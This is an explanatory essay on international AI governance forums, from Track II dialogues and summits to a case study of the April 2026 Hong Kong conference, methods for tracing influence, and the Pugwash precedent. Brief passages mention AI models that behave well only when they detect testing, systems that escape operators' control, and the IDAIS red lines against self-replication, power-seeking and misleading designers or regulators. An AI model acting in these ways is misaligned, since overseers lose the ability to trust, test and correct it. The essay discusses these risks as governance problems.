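# International AI governance forums: how academic conferences and expert dialogues influence governments and companies

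## Kinds of AI governance forum and how their results can reach governments and companies

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and informal expectations that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. An international AI governance forum is any meeting, recurring or one-off, where people from several countries discuss the subject. Such forums have multiplied since 2023. The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted later ones. The United Nations opened its Global Dialogue in July 2026. Universities also hold conferences, and scientists, retired generals and company researchers meet in private. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West alone.

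Hardly any of these meetings can compel a government or a company to act. Supporters value them because participants may take home an idea, a draft text or a useful contact that later changes a decision. Others doubt that this happens much. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, that he had met such scepticism both inside and outside government. Depending on the kind of meeting, results can reach a ministry by very different routes, such as a public text endorsed by 88 governments and organisations or a private conversation between old colleagues.

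### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks are between academics, former officials, company researchers and other experts, none of whom represent a government. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outside experts, and the officials often attend in a private capacity.

A Princeton University study adopts Joseph Montville's definition of Track II as unofficial interaction that helps leaders by exploring possible solutions without the demands of formal bargaining. Montville gave Track II a second purpose, educating public opinion so that leaders could more safely take risks for peace.

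The United States and China have used all three formats. Their governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called it "shambolic" and said poor preparation had left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. According to Concordia AI, which follows AI safety policy in China, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again in the two years before they agreed, in 2026, to restart. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reported that a Track II group was meeting in Thailand while the envoys were in Geneva. Its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *Third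 China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, put attendance at about 40 and listed AI among the topics.

The border between Track 1.5 and Track II is loose in practice, and a participant's access to decision-makers matters more than the meeting's label. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, note that Track II participants may have close professional links to their governments so long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. They also expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts. Founders Pledge, which has funded several such talks, writes in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that both sides tend to assume everyone will brief their own officials afterwards, and that a dialogue without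 that link may achieve little.

### Five kinds of forum

The convener of a forum largely decides who comes and what they produce.

| Kind of forum | Convener | Participants | Usual output | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic conference | University or research institute | Scholars, with some policymakers and executives | Talks and an organisers' summary | None | Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference, April 2026 |
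| Track II or Track 1.5 dialogue | Think tanks, universities, sometimes a party or state body | Experts and former officials; in Track 1.5 also serving officials | Private briefings, sometimes a joint statement | None | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security |
| Government summit | Host government | Leaders, ministers, invited companies and experts | A declaration, sometimes company pledges | None | New Delhi summit, February 2026 |
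| UN body | UN General Assembly | Member states, often with outside organisations | Resolutions, chairs' summaries, expert reports | Usually none | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 |
| Industry body | Companies | Company staff | Joint letters and shared practices | None, unless a law or contract adopts them | Information Technology Industry Council |

Academic conferences are the most open of the five kinds of forum and rarely try to write a joint text. HKU (2026), the host university, reports that the Hong Kong conference attracted over 400 registrations. Its 38 speakers included the chief executive of the AI company SenseTime.

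Summits usually end with a declaration that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the Indian declaration. Companies may add voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no regulator can enforce as such. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that sixteen developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) pledged at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to test their models and protect them from theft.

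A UN resolution often has no more legal force than a summit declaration. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* explains that most General Assembly resolutions create no obligation, often because states settled on vague wording to reach agreement at all. It adds that a precise recommendation can still have an effect. The Assembly can also set up new bodies, and in August 2025 it created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue's first session drew delegations from 163 countries and ended in a co-chairs' summary. Such a summary is the chairs' account of the discussion. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes its careful term for the common ground, "emerging convergence", which commits no delegation to anything.

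The UN terms "intergovernmental" and "multi-stakeholder" cause confusion. R. David Edelman, who took part in UN expert talks on cybersecurity and now takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast that an intergovernmental process generally excludes companies and civil society, while a multi-stakeholder process includes them. He thinks the difference matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons because private companies invented AI with help from academia, and no state has a monopoly on it.

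Industry bodies work mostly by lobbying and by agreeing on common practices. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter asking the US Congress to write the country's AI safety institute into law. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The safety institute also ran a consortium of more than 200 organisations, which fits no single row of the table because its members included companies, universities and public agencies.

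### The Chatham House Rule and talks that publish nothing

Many expert meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that adopted it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else present. An official can therefore put a proposal from the meeting in a memo, without attribution. The Rule does not make the discussion secret, though people often think it does. When a meeting needs stricter confidentiality, Chatham House holds it "off the record" instead.

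Some organisers go beyond the Chatham House Rule and withhold the list of participants or any account of the discussion. Guest and colleagues mention that taking part can endanger careers, since outsiders may think that an American who meets Chinese experts, or the reverse, is helping an adversary. Guest and Williams (2024) worry in *Topics for track IIs* that a participant might pass on knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or let slip how advanced a country's systems already are. Governments also have an interest in secrecy. Edelman said that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024), the Brookings and Tsinghua teams chose discretion partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

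Expert dialogues can inform governments even when they are kept from the public. In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions in Geneva. The public learned of the meetings the following year from the *Financial Times*. The organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which cites the *Financial Times* report. The big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

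There is a case for publishing at least something. Guest and colleagues argue that if experts in both countries are known to worry about the same risk, neither side can so easily excuse inaction by assuming that the other would not reciprocate. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept their discussions private but began to publish a glossary of how each government's agencies define terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", without forcing a common definition.

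### How a meeting can change a position

Researchers who study peace talks use "transfer" to mean the spread of a dialogue's effects from the participants to wider groups and policies. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, uses the term and warns that some of the evidence on whether dialogues work is "dubious". Founders Pledge lists seven overlapping ways unofficial talks could work, from exchanging information to providing back channels in a crisis, but doesn't present the list as proof that they do. Results from any of the five kinds of forum can reach governments and companies through people, wording, evidence, institutions or personal contacts.

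A forum's results reach a government or company most directly when a participant already works there. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the Geneva talks, so nobody needed to pass the discussion on to those companies. An expert who sits on a ministry's advisory committee can likewise bring a forum's results to a government.

Governments can also adopt wording from expert dialogues, since officials are short of time. Edelman recalled that people in government cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write fifty-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders who can. In April 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams reported a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That November, ITU notes, Washington and Beijing agreed that only humans would hold nuclear launch authority. The two statements are very similar,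 but Concordia AI credits the agreement to the official dialogue of May 2024, which Hass thought very poor. Both the expert and official dialogues may have contributed.

A forum may instead change what officials believe to be true. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, headed an international group of scientists whose interim report on the safety of advanced AI came out alongside the Seoul summit. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such work has an advantage because scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are. The UN's 40-member panel is to supply an annual report that leaves governments to decide how to act on its findings. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the description of this report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

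Some new AI governance institutions have been announced or launched at summits. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced AI, at the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records that Chinese institutions launched their counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit of February 2025. A launch at a summit is weak evidence that the summit caused it, because a government that already plans to create an institute has good reason to wait for the summit's publicity before announcing it.

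The last route is through contacts that officials use later. A former senior US official who joined the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that people like him can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues still in government. The American team also met Pentagon officials before it left for Thailand.

### Four marks of influence

Claims that a forum changed something are common and usually hard to check. ITU writes that statements from expert dialogues have "informed" official negotiations, which could mean that negotiators copied a clause or that they received a statement and never read it. One participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without earlier Track II work, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the November 2023 meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi. That may well be right, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in saying so. Participants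 also tend to be optimistic. When Kimmel asked six people from Track II and AI safety work and seven former US officials to rate topics for US–China talks, the first group thought progress was more feasible on nearly every topic. The sample was small and recruited mostly through professional contacts, but the gap is a reason to look for evidence beyond participants' own accounts.

Four marks make such claims easier to judge:

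1. Timing: someone voiced the idea at the forum before the government or company changed its position.
2. Wording: the official text uses language distinctive of the forum.
3. A named carrier: an identifiable person took the idea from the forum to the people who decided.
4. No simpler explanation: nothing more ordinary accounts for the change equally well.

In an invented example, an engineer at a Track II meeting in Lisbon in March proposes that operators warn the authorities whenever they lose control of an AI system, and she coins the term "stray-agent notice" for the warning. In October, the government of Norland, an imaginary country, issues a rule requiring stray-agent notices within 72 hours. The organisers announce that the Lisbon meeting shaped the rule.

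The claim passes the timing test if the ministry's January draft contains no such duty and the May draft does. If the duty was already there in January, the claim fails, and the engineer may have been repeating something she had heard from the ministry. The claim easily passes the wording test because nobody used the phrase before Lisbon. It would have failed if the rule had required "timely reporting of serious incidents", which any competent official could have written without help. The claim would pass the carrier test if, for example, the ministry's minutes showed that Ines Duarte, who was in Lisbon, gave the drafting committee a two-page note in April. A statement from the organisers that "participants briefed officials" would not be enough.

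The fourth mark is the hardest. Suppose a runaway system had shut down Norland's hospital booking service in April. The ministry would then have wanted a warning rule whether or not anyone had gone to Lisbon, so the claim that the meeting produced the rule would fail. The meeting would still have supplied the rule's name and perhaps its design. If Norland's data-protection law also sets a limit of 72 hours, the rule's deadline probably came from that law.

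Some of these signs of influence matter more than others. If a government or company already had the idea before the forum met, the forum was not its source, although the meeting might still have strengthened the case for it. If the wording does not match, or nobody can identify who or what carried the idea from the forum, the claim of influence is unproven. Researchers can never rule out every simpler explanation.

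Tracing influence through documents also favours forums that publish. The Chatham House Rule is designed to hide who carried an idea, and a meeting with no published record also hides when the idea was raised and how it was worded, so the talks that governments find most useful could leave the least evidence. Founders Pledge observes that officials can learn from who attends a dialogue and who defers to whom, and this knowledge may change a government's view of a rival without changing its policy documents. A lack of written evidence is therefore a reason to withhold judgement on private talks, but it is a stronger sign that a public conference had little influence.

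## The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference of April 2026

The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference took place at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) on 10 and 11 April 2026. It is a good case to study closely because the organisers published a summary of every session and the names of nearly all the speakers.

### Conveners and mission

HKU's Centre for Interdisciplinary Dynamics: Ethics, AI and Society, known as IDEAS, convened the conference. Herman Cappelen, the philosopher who directs the centre, chaired a five-member organising committee. Four members work at HKU, and the fifth, Barry Smith, works at the University of London.

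In its mission statement, HKU IDEAS points out that 80 per cent of the world's people live outside China and the United States, and argues that a debate centred on their rivalry risks producing rules that suit nobody else. The conference's stated theme was "inclusivity beyond the US-China binary", and the organisers presented Hong Kong as a bridge between East and West and between the Global North and South.

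HKU counted 400-odd registrations, which the organisers later described as participants, so the audience may have been smaller. Three of the eleven sessions were about education, and in another the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein discussed AI and personal autonomy by video. Members of the organising committee moderated nine of the sessions.

### What the governance sessions concluded

Two sessions dealt directly with relations between states. One was a conversation about China–US technology governance between Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Mark Wu of Harvard Law School and Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the *Sinica* podcast. HKU IDS's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* (2026), a summary from the data science institute that houses IDEAS, lists four points from it:

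- Many countries, companies and institutions shape AI besides the two powers.
- Governance has to cover the use of AI in industry and society as well as the most advanced models.
- China's rules combine risk management with support for innovation, and outsiders who see only censorship misread them.
- Hong Kong could host exchanges between different legal and political systems.

The other was a panel on geopolitics with three speakers from mainland institutions, one from Singapore and one from a consultancy in Hong Kong. It produced the conference's most concrete conclusion, that voluntary principles are not enough. According to the institute's summary, effective governance depends on standards, reporting requirements, procurement rules and oversight. The panel also discussed open technologies and shared infrastructure as ways to let more countries take part in developing AI.

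It is unclear whether all five panellists agreed. The organisers write only that the discussion "addressed the role of" such mechanisms in a second, fuller summary, HKU IDEAS's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026*. They add that the panel considered whether states and companies can cooperate while each has an incentive to get ahead of the others, but they record no answer.

The remaining governance sessions had less to do with diplomacy. The law panel observed that traditional law depends on a clear cause and an identifiable culprit, and that cases involving AI often have neither. Panel member Pushan Dutt of the business school INSEAD said privacy regulation was well meant but "really quite expensive" for smaller companies. A panel on philosophy warned that words like "assistant" and "agent" bring in assumptions from human psychology that can distort legal reasoning. On the values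 panel, Bolor Battsengel, a former vice minister in Mongolia, proposed judging technology by its effect on the poorest people. In the closing keynote, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School used health care to argue that each sector needs its own rules, noting that even appointment-scheduling software can affect who gets access to care.

Neither the organisers' two summaries nor HKU's press release mentions a joint statement. The organisers describe AI governance as a continuing process and write that the discussions did not present "definitive answers". HKU presented this as a strength, calling Hong Kong a bridge between systems that does not seek "uniform consensus". By contrast, a Hong Kong summit of leaders from more than 50 universities in November 2026 ended with a joint declaration on higher education and AI, as reported in Media OutReach Newswire's *"Global University Presidents and Leaders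 Summit 2026" Concludes Successfully in Hong Kong* (2026).

The conference's influence is harder to trace because there is no agreed text. Anyone comparing a later policy with what was said at the conference has to use the organisers' paraphrases, which seldom identify who made a point. Independent accounts are also scarce. The selected press coverage in HKU IDEAS's *Media Coverage of Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* comes from four outlets, all from Hong Kong or mainland China.

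### Who spoke and who was missing

The organisers counted 38 speakers, but their two summaries list 34 people, including moderators, under the eleven sessions. A separate list, HKU IDEAS's *Keynote Speakers*, adds Jeffrey Lehman of New York University Shanghai. The table counts the 34 by the places the organisers list for them.

| Listed place | Universities | Companies | Other bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
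| Hong Kong | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| China, without mention of Hong Kong | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| United States | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Singapore | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two places | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 4 | 5 | 34 |

These numbers fit the mission poorly. The conference was about the 80 per cent, but about three-quarters of its 34 named speakers had a listed tie to China, Hong Kong or the United States, which account for the other 20 per cent. Six of the remaining nine came from Britain or Singapore. None of the 34 had a listed base in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The mission statement had also promised experts from continental Europe, but the organisers list nobody there.

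None of the 34 is listed with a post in a ministry or regulator. The closest were Anoop Singh, a fellow of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and Genie Gan, who chairs the cybersecurity group of a Singapore trade association and sits on a national cybersecurity committee there. Battsengel and Julian Huppert, a former British member of parliament, had left office. By the definitions used for diplomatic talks, the conference was much closer to Track II than to Track 1.5.

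No American developer of frontier AI appears either. George Chen, on the geopolitics panel, is a former Meta policy director who now works for a consultancy. Among Chinese companies, SenseTime had two speakers, Alibaba's research institute had one, and DeepSeek had none. The reason for the American companies' absence is unknown, and they may not have been invited. The location alone does not explain it, since an OpenAI representative joined a panel at another Hong Kong summit in May 2025 (HKU, 2025).

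### Speakers who could take ideas to decision-makers

Five of the Chinese speakers hold positions from which they could have relayed the discussion to a government or a company. Xue Lan has the best access to government. He chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and belongs to a UN committee of experts on public administration, according to the introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He also helped found CnAISDA, the safety association launched at the Paris summit. If the Hong Kong discussion changed his mind, it could have changed the advice Chinese officials receive.

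On 30 April, less than three weeks after the conference, Xue spoke at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. A transcript appears in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China and described Chinese policy as a balance between innovation and safety. Both points closely match the summary of his Hong Kong session.

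Of the four marks of influence, the timing fits and Xue himself would be the carrier. But the wording is too common to prove anything, and his remarks in Washington did not depart from the Chinese government's existing position. A much simpler explanation is that Xue, who has spent his career studying science and technology policy, probably took the same views to both cities.

Two later texts by Xue contain no trace of the conference. In a speech published in July, he argued that AI has entered its "second half", in which institutions and practical use matter more than better models. The Hong Kong sessions had a similar theme, but he based his argument on the history of the car and on academic studies of technology. At the end of July, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). In it he defended the World AI Cooperation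 Organization, which China initiated, as a complement to the United Nations. He also said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present, which made China's leadership "all the more important". That is closer to Beijing's position than to the conference's call to look beyond the United States and China.

Xu Li, the chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, would not have needed to persuade anyone else in order to act on the discussion. He told the conference that AI products should "amplify human potential" and not replace human creativity or judgement. Crediting the conference with a change at SenseTime would require a product rule that the company adopted after April and that drew on the discussion. A rule that merely matched Xu's own remarks would not be enough, because he could have brought the idea to the conference from the company.

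The other three sat on the geopolitics panel. Xiao Qian is vice dean of Xue's institute and deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, so she could influence what American and Chinese experts discuss in private. Lin Yonghua is vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and could affect how the academy builds and tests its systems. Fu Hongyu directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute and could take a proposal to the company's policy staff.

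The published record has too little detail to test any of these three routes. The organisers quote only one panellist, Gan, and attribute no proposal to Xiao, Lin or Fu. It is unclear whether any of the three recommended procurement rules, first heard the idea there or disagreed with it. Without that information, neither timing nor wording can be compared with what their institutions did later, so any influence on those institutions is unproven.

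### Other forums in the city, and the Hong Kong government

A much larger meeting opened in Hong Kong on 13 April, two days after the HKU conference ended. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, held its Asia-Pacific summit there with the Hong Kong government as host. It reported around 1,000 participants. Hong Kong's Chief Executive, John Lee, and Zhuang Rongwen, the minister in charge of China's internet regulator, spoke at the opening. Ministers from Slovakia and Nicaragua also gave speeches. Digital Watch's *World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit opens in Hong Kong* (2026) lists a ministerial meeting and a dialogue between governments and businesses on the programme.

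The summit also had a forum on AI security. According to China Daily (2026), the forum's organisers included China's national computer emergency response centre. The chief engineer of the internet regulator attended, and so did Daniel Cheung, the acting head of Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office.

The summit brought together serving officials, whom the HKU conference lacked, but its ideas came largely from governments. Its theme included "a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy. If that phrase appeared in a later Chinese policy document, that would not be evidence of the summit's influence.

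Tsinghua, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the National University of Singapore convened a forum on 2 December, at which Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, spoke. *"2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛"在香港举行* (法治日报, 2026), an article in China's *Legal Daily*, reports two high-level dialogues and four specialist sessions, with speakers from Britain, Singapore, mainland China and international organisations. Lam also chaired the first of a series of lectures on the rule of law and AI governance. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the organisers released research intended partly as policy advice.

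The Hong Kong government's review of its laws for AI was well advanced before the forum met, so Lam's presence did not mean that the forum shaped his policy. 界面's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026), which covered the event, reported that the government had reviewed more than 600 existing laws and was considering changes to suit AI. The Hong Kong newspaper *Sing Tao* (星島日報) had reported the same figure on 5 November in *法律周2026探討AI挑戰 林定國強調法律界須堅守以人為本與誠信原則* (2026).

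Officials also attend smaller academic meetings in the city. Cheung opened a workshop on AI governance technology at Lingnan University on 27 November, which the organisers expected about 150 people to attend. According to Asia Research News' *Four universities co-host International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (2026), he said the government would appoint a Commissioner for AI. The named speakers at HKU in April included no local officials, which was therefore not typical of university events.

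The Hong Kong government is still a natural place to look for effects of the April conference, because some of its later plans resemble what the panels discussed. In September, Lee's annual Policy Address set out a seven-part strategy on AI risk. He said the Digital Policy Office would require suppliers of AI products to declare that they meet the government's requirements, according to *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026), from the government's news service. Lam added that his department would study who is liable when an AI product causes an accident. In April, the geopolitics panel had mentioned procurement rules and the law panel had discussed liability.

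The legal part of the resemblance comes from the government's review of its laws, which began before the conference. Lam chaired the first meeting of the committee behind the review on 6 March, five weeks earlier, according to *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026). The conference might still have added a question to the review.

Procurement is a slightly better candidate, since Lee announced the supplier declaration after the conference, but only the timing supports it. Many governments use their purchasing power to set standards, and "procurement rules" is a common phrase. Nobody has named a person who took the idea from the panel to the Digital Policy Office. Even if the office picked it up in April, its acting head attended the World Internet Conference's security forum that same week and could have heard it there.

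### The argument over Hong Kong as a venue

Brian Wong, an HKU philosopher who sat on the organising committee and moderated both geopolitical sessions, has argued for Hong Kong as a meeting place since well before the conference. In *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement*, Wong (2024) wrote that the city has more freedom and room for manoeuvre than the rest of China, though he conceded that political forces had transformed its institutions.

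By April 2026 Wong's argument had broadened from the United States and China to the rest of the world. In *Hong Kong's Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power*, he wrote that his main lesson from the conference was the importance of middle powers that hedge between Washington and Beijing. He wants Hong Kong to arbitrate disputes about AI, develop benchmarks for regulation and host UN bodies. He points to its common-law courts, its closeness to the technology companies of Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and its access to Google and X, which mainland users lack. He and Tony Chan, another speaker at the conference, called for an annual summit on AI ethics with more participants from under-represented countries in *Hong Kong is the hub for China's AI IPOs* (2026).

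International legal bodies have shown some confidence in Hong Kong. The International Organization for Mediation chose the city for its headquarters, and the judiciary has announced an international commercial court, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026). UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law, set up an Asia-Pacific liaison office there in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Lam* (2025).

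This is better evidence that Hong Kong suits commercial arbitration than that it suits frank talks. A company arbitrating a contract needs reliable judges, but a scientist deciding whether to discuss her country's AI programme has other worries, such as who is in the room and whether her remarks could get her into trouble. The April conference is more direct evidence, since it put Harvard professors on the same programme as people from Tsinghua, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy. Such people can also meet elsewhere, though, as Xue's visit to Washington later that month shows.

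The main objections concern the national security law and the city's closeness to Beijing. China's legislature imposed the law on Hong Kong in 2020, and its offences include collusion with foreign forces. Critics can reasonably fear that it deters foreign experts or makes local ones more guarded. The conference's published record neither confirms nor rules this out. The organisers mention no withdrawals, but their summaries would not reveal whether anyone quietly declined an invitation or left something out of a speech. OpenAI's appearance in May 2025 shows that the law had not kept every American developer away from events in Hong Kong. Wong notes, without giving a reason, that OpenAI's services remain unavailable to users in the city.

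Hong Kong's closeness to Beijing is easier to document. In *Speech by CE at World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit* (2026), Chief Executive John Lee praised the city's common law, free flow of information and "deep integration into national development strategies". In July the city's privacy commissioner presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative to a panel in Singapore, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong privacy chief promotes AI governance regional ties in Singapore* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held each year in Shanghai, launched a Hong Kong offshoot in January, where Lee outlined his AI plans, according to Wang's *John Lee outlines AI strategy at inaugural WAIC Up summit* (2026).

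Lam planned to submit more than a hundred amendments to bring Hong Kong's statutes into line with its constitutional order under China, according to 星島日報's *律政司司長林定國專訪* (2026). He denied that this was "decolonisation". 香港中通社 reported that the work included revising the arbitration law, which matters to anyone who hopes to bring AI disputes to the city. The planned amendments do not by themselves show that Hong Kong's courts have become less independent.

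Hong Kong is a poor candidate for neutral ground because its government promotes one side's diplomatic initiative abroad, although none of this shows that Beijing influenced the HKU programme. The city's closeness to Beijing can also help a foreign expert who wants Chinese officials to hear an argument. Singapore, which also has common law, is an obvious alternative for participants who would rather meet elsewhere. Wong warns that Singapore has already introduced a governance framework for AI agents and is investing heavily in research on AI, law and public policy.

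## The view that expert dialogue comes first and governments follow

Many people who run expert dialogues regard them as preparation for talks between governments. States cannot agree on how to handle a danger until they have some common idea of what it is. Experts can start working that out earlier because nothing they say commits anyone. By the time governments negotiate, the experts may have defined the terms and ruled out the proposals that don't work. By this standard the Hong Kong conference achieved little, since it produced no agreed text that officials could use.

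### Epistemic communities

The theory behind this view is more than thirty years old. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

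- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and how policies would affect it
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound
- a common policy project, presumably pursued because they think it will make people better off

Haas traced the influence of expert networks to uncertainty. A government may be unable to estimate what a policy will lead to, and the policy's success may depend on what other governments choose. The government needs an account of how some physical or social process works, which only specialists can supply, rather than guesses about a rival's intentions. Officials therefore turn to experts, whose interpretation of the problem helps them decide where their country's interests lie. If members of the network then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of how those institutions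 routinely work. A government they have persuaded may also persuade others.

AI fits the starting conditions of this theory well. In 2023, few ministries had a position on AI models that behave well only when they can detect that someone is testing them. Experts who explain such a problem early have a chance to shape a ministry's position before officials commit to one. By contrast, a trade ministry already knows what it wants from a tariff negotiation, and an economist is unlikely to change that.

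Haas wrote that the distribution of power between states still strongly conditions how far governments follow experts, and he did not claim that experts usually win. One study in the special issue, on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that specialists could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most later research dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and examined single cases. Even taken together, such studies cannot show how often experts agreed and governments ignored them.

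### Pugwash and the 1972 missile treaty

The best-known precedent is nuclear arms control. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the private conferences that followed took its name. AI scientists who met in Beijing cited this period in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

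Experts are said to have given governments the surprising idea that defences against nuclear missiles can make both sides less safe. If one country builds defences, its rival will build more missiles because it expects fewer to get through. Defences may also tempt the country that has them to strike first, because they would then have to stop only the rival's surviving missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two defended sites each.

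*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of arms control. In Adler's account, politicians selected the experts' ideas, which then took hold and spread at home and abroad. The ideas therefore passed from American experts to Washington and then to Moscow. This differs from the simple picture in which experts from two countries reach agreement and both governments adopt it.

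The American steps are well documented. Strategists in the United States had published the main arguments against missile defences by the early 1960s. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who knew these arguments well, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, shortly after attending a Pugwash meeting in Moscow. Historians also know that the arguments reached Soviet scientists. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented them at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. They did not persuade the Soviet government quickly. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected limits on defences when President Johnson pressed him in June 1967.

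The reasons Moscow changed its position between 1967 and 1972 are less certain. Soviet scientists who had been to Pugwash had access to the leadership, but the leadership also had ordinary reasons to want a treaty. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the Americans had started to build their own. Wiesner could have learned the arguments from colleagues in Massachusetts, so Washington did not need the conferences to hear them. Pugwash's distinctive contribution would have been to carry the idea to Moscow, but the evidence of its effect is weakest there.

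### The IDAIS statements

The nearest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), founded by the scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Unlike many private dialogues, IDAIS has ended each meeting with a public statement with named signatories.

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Its statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks from uncontrolled development of frontier AI. The IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 19 signatories. Most were academics, and one headed the AI division of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

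In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists became much more specific. They proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

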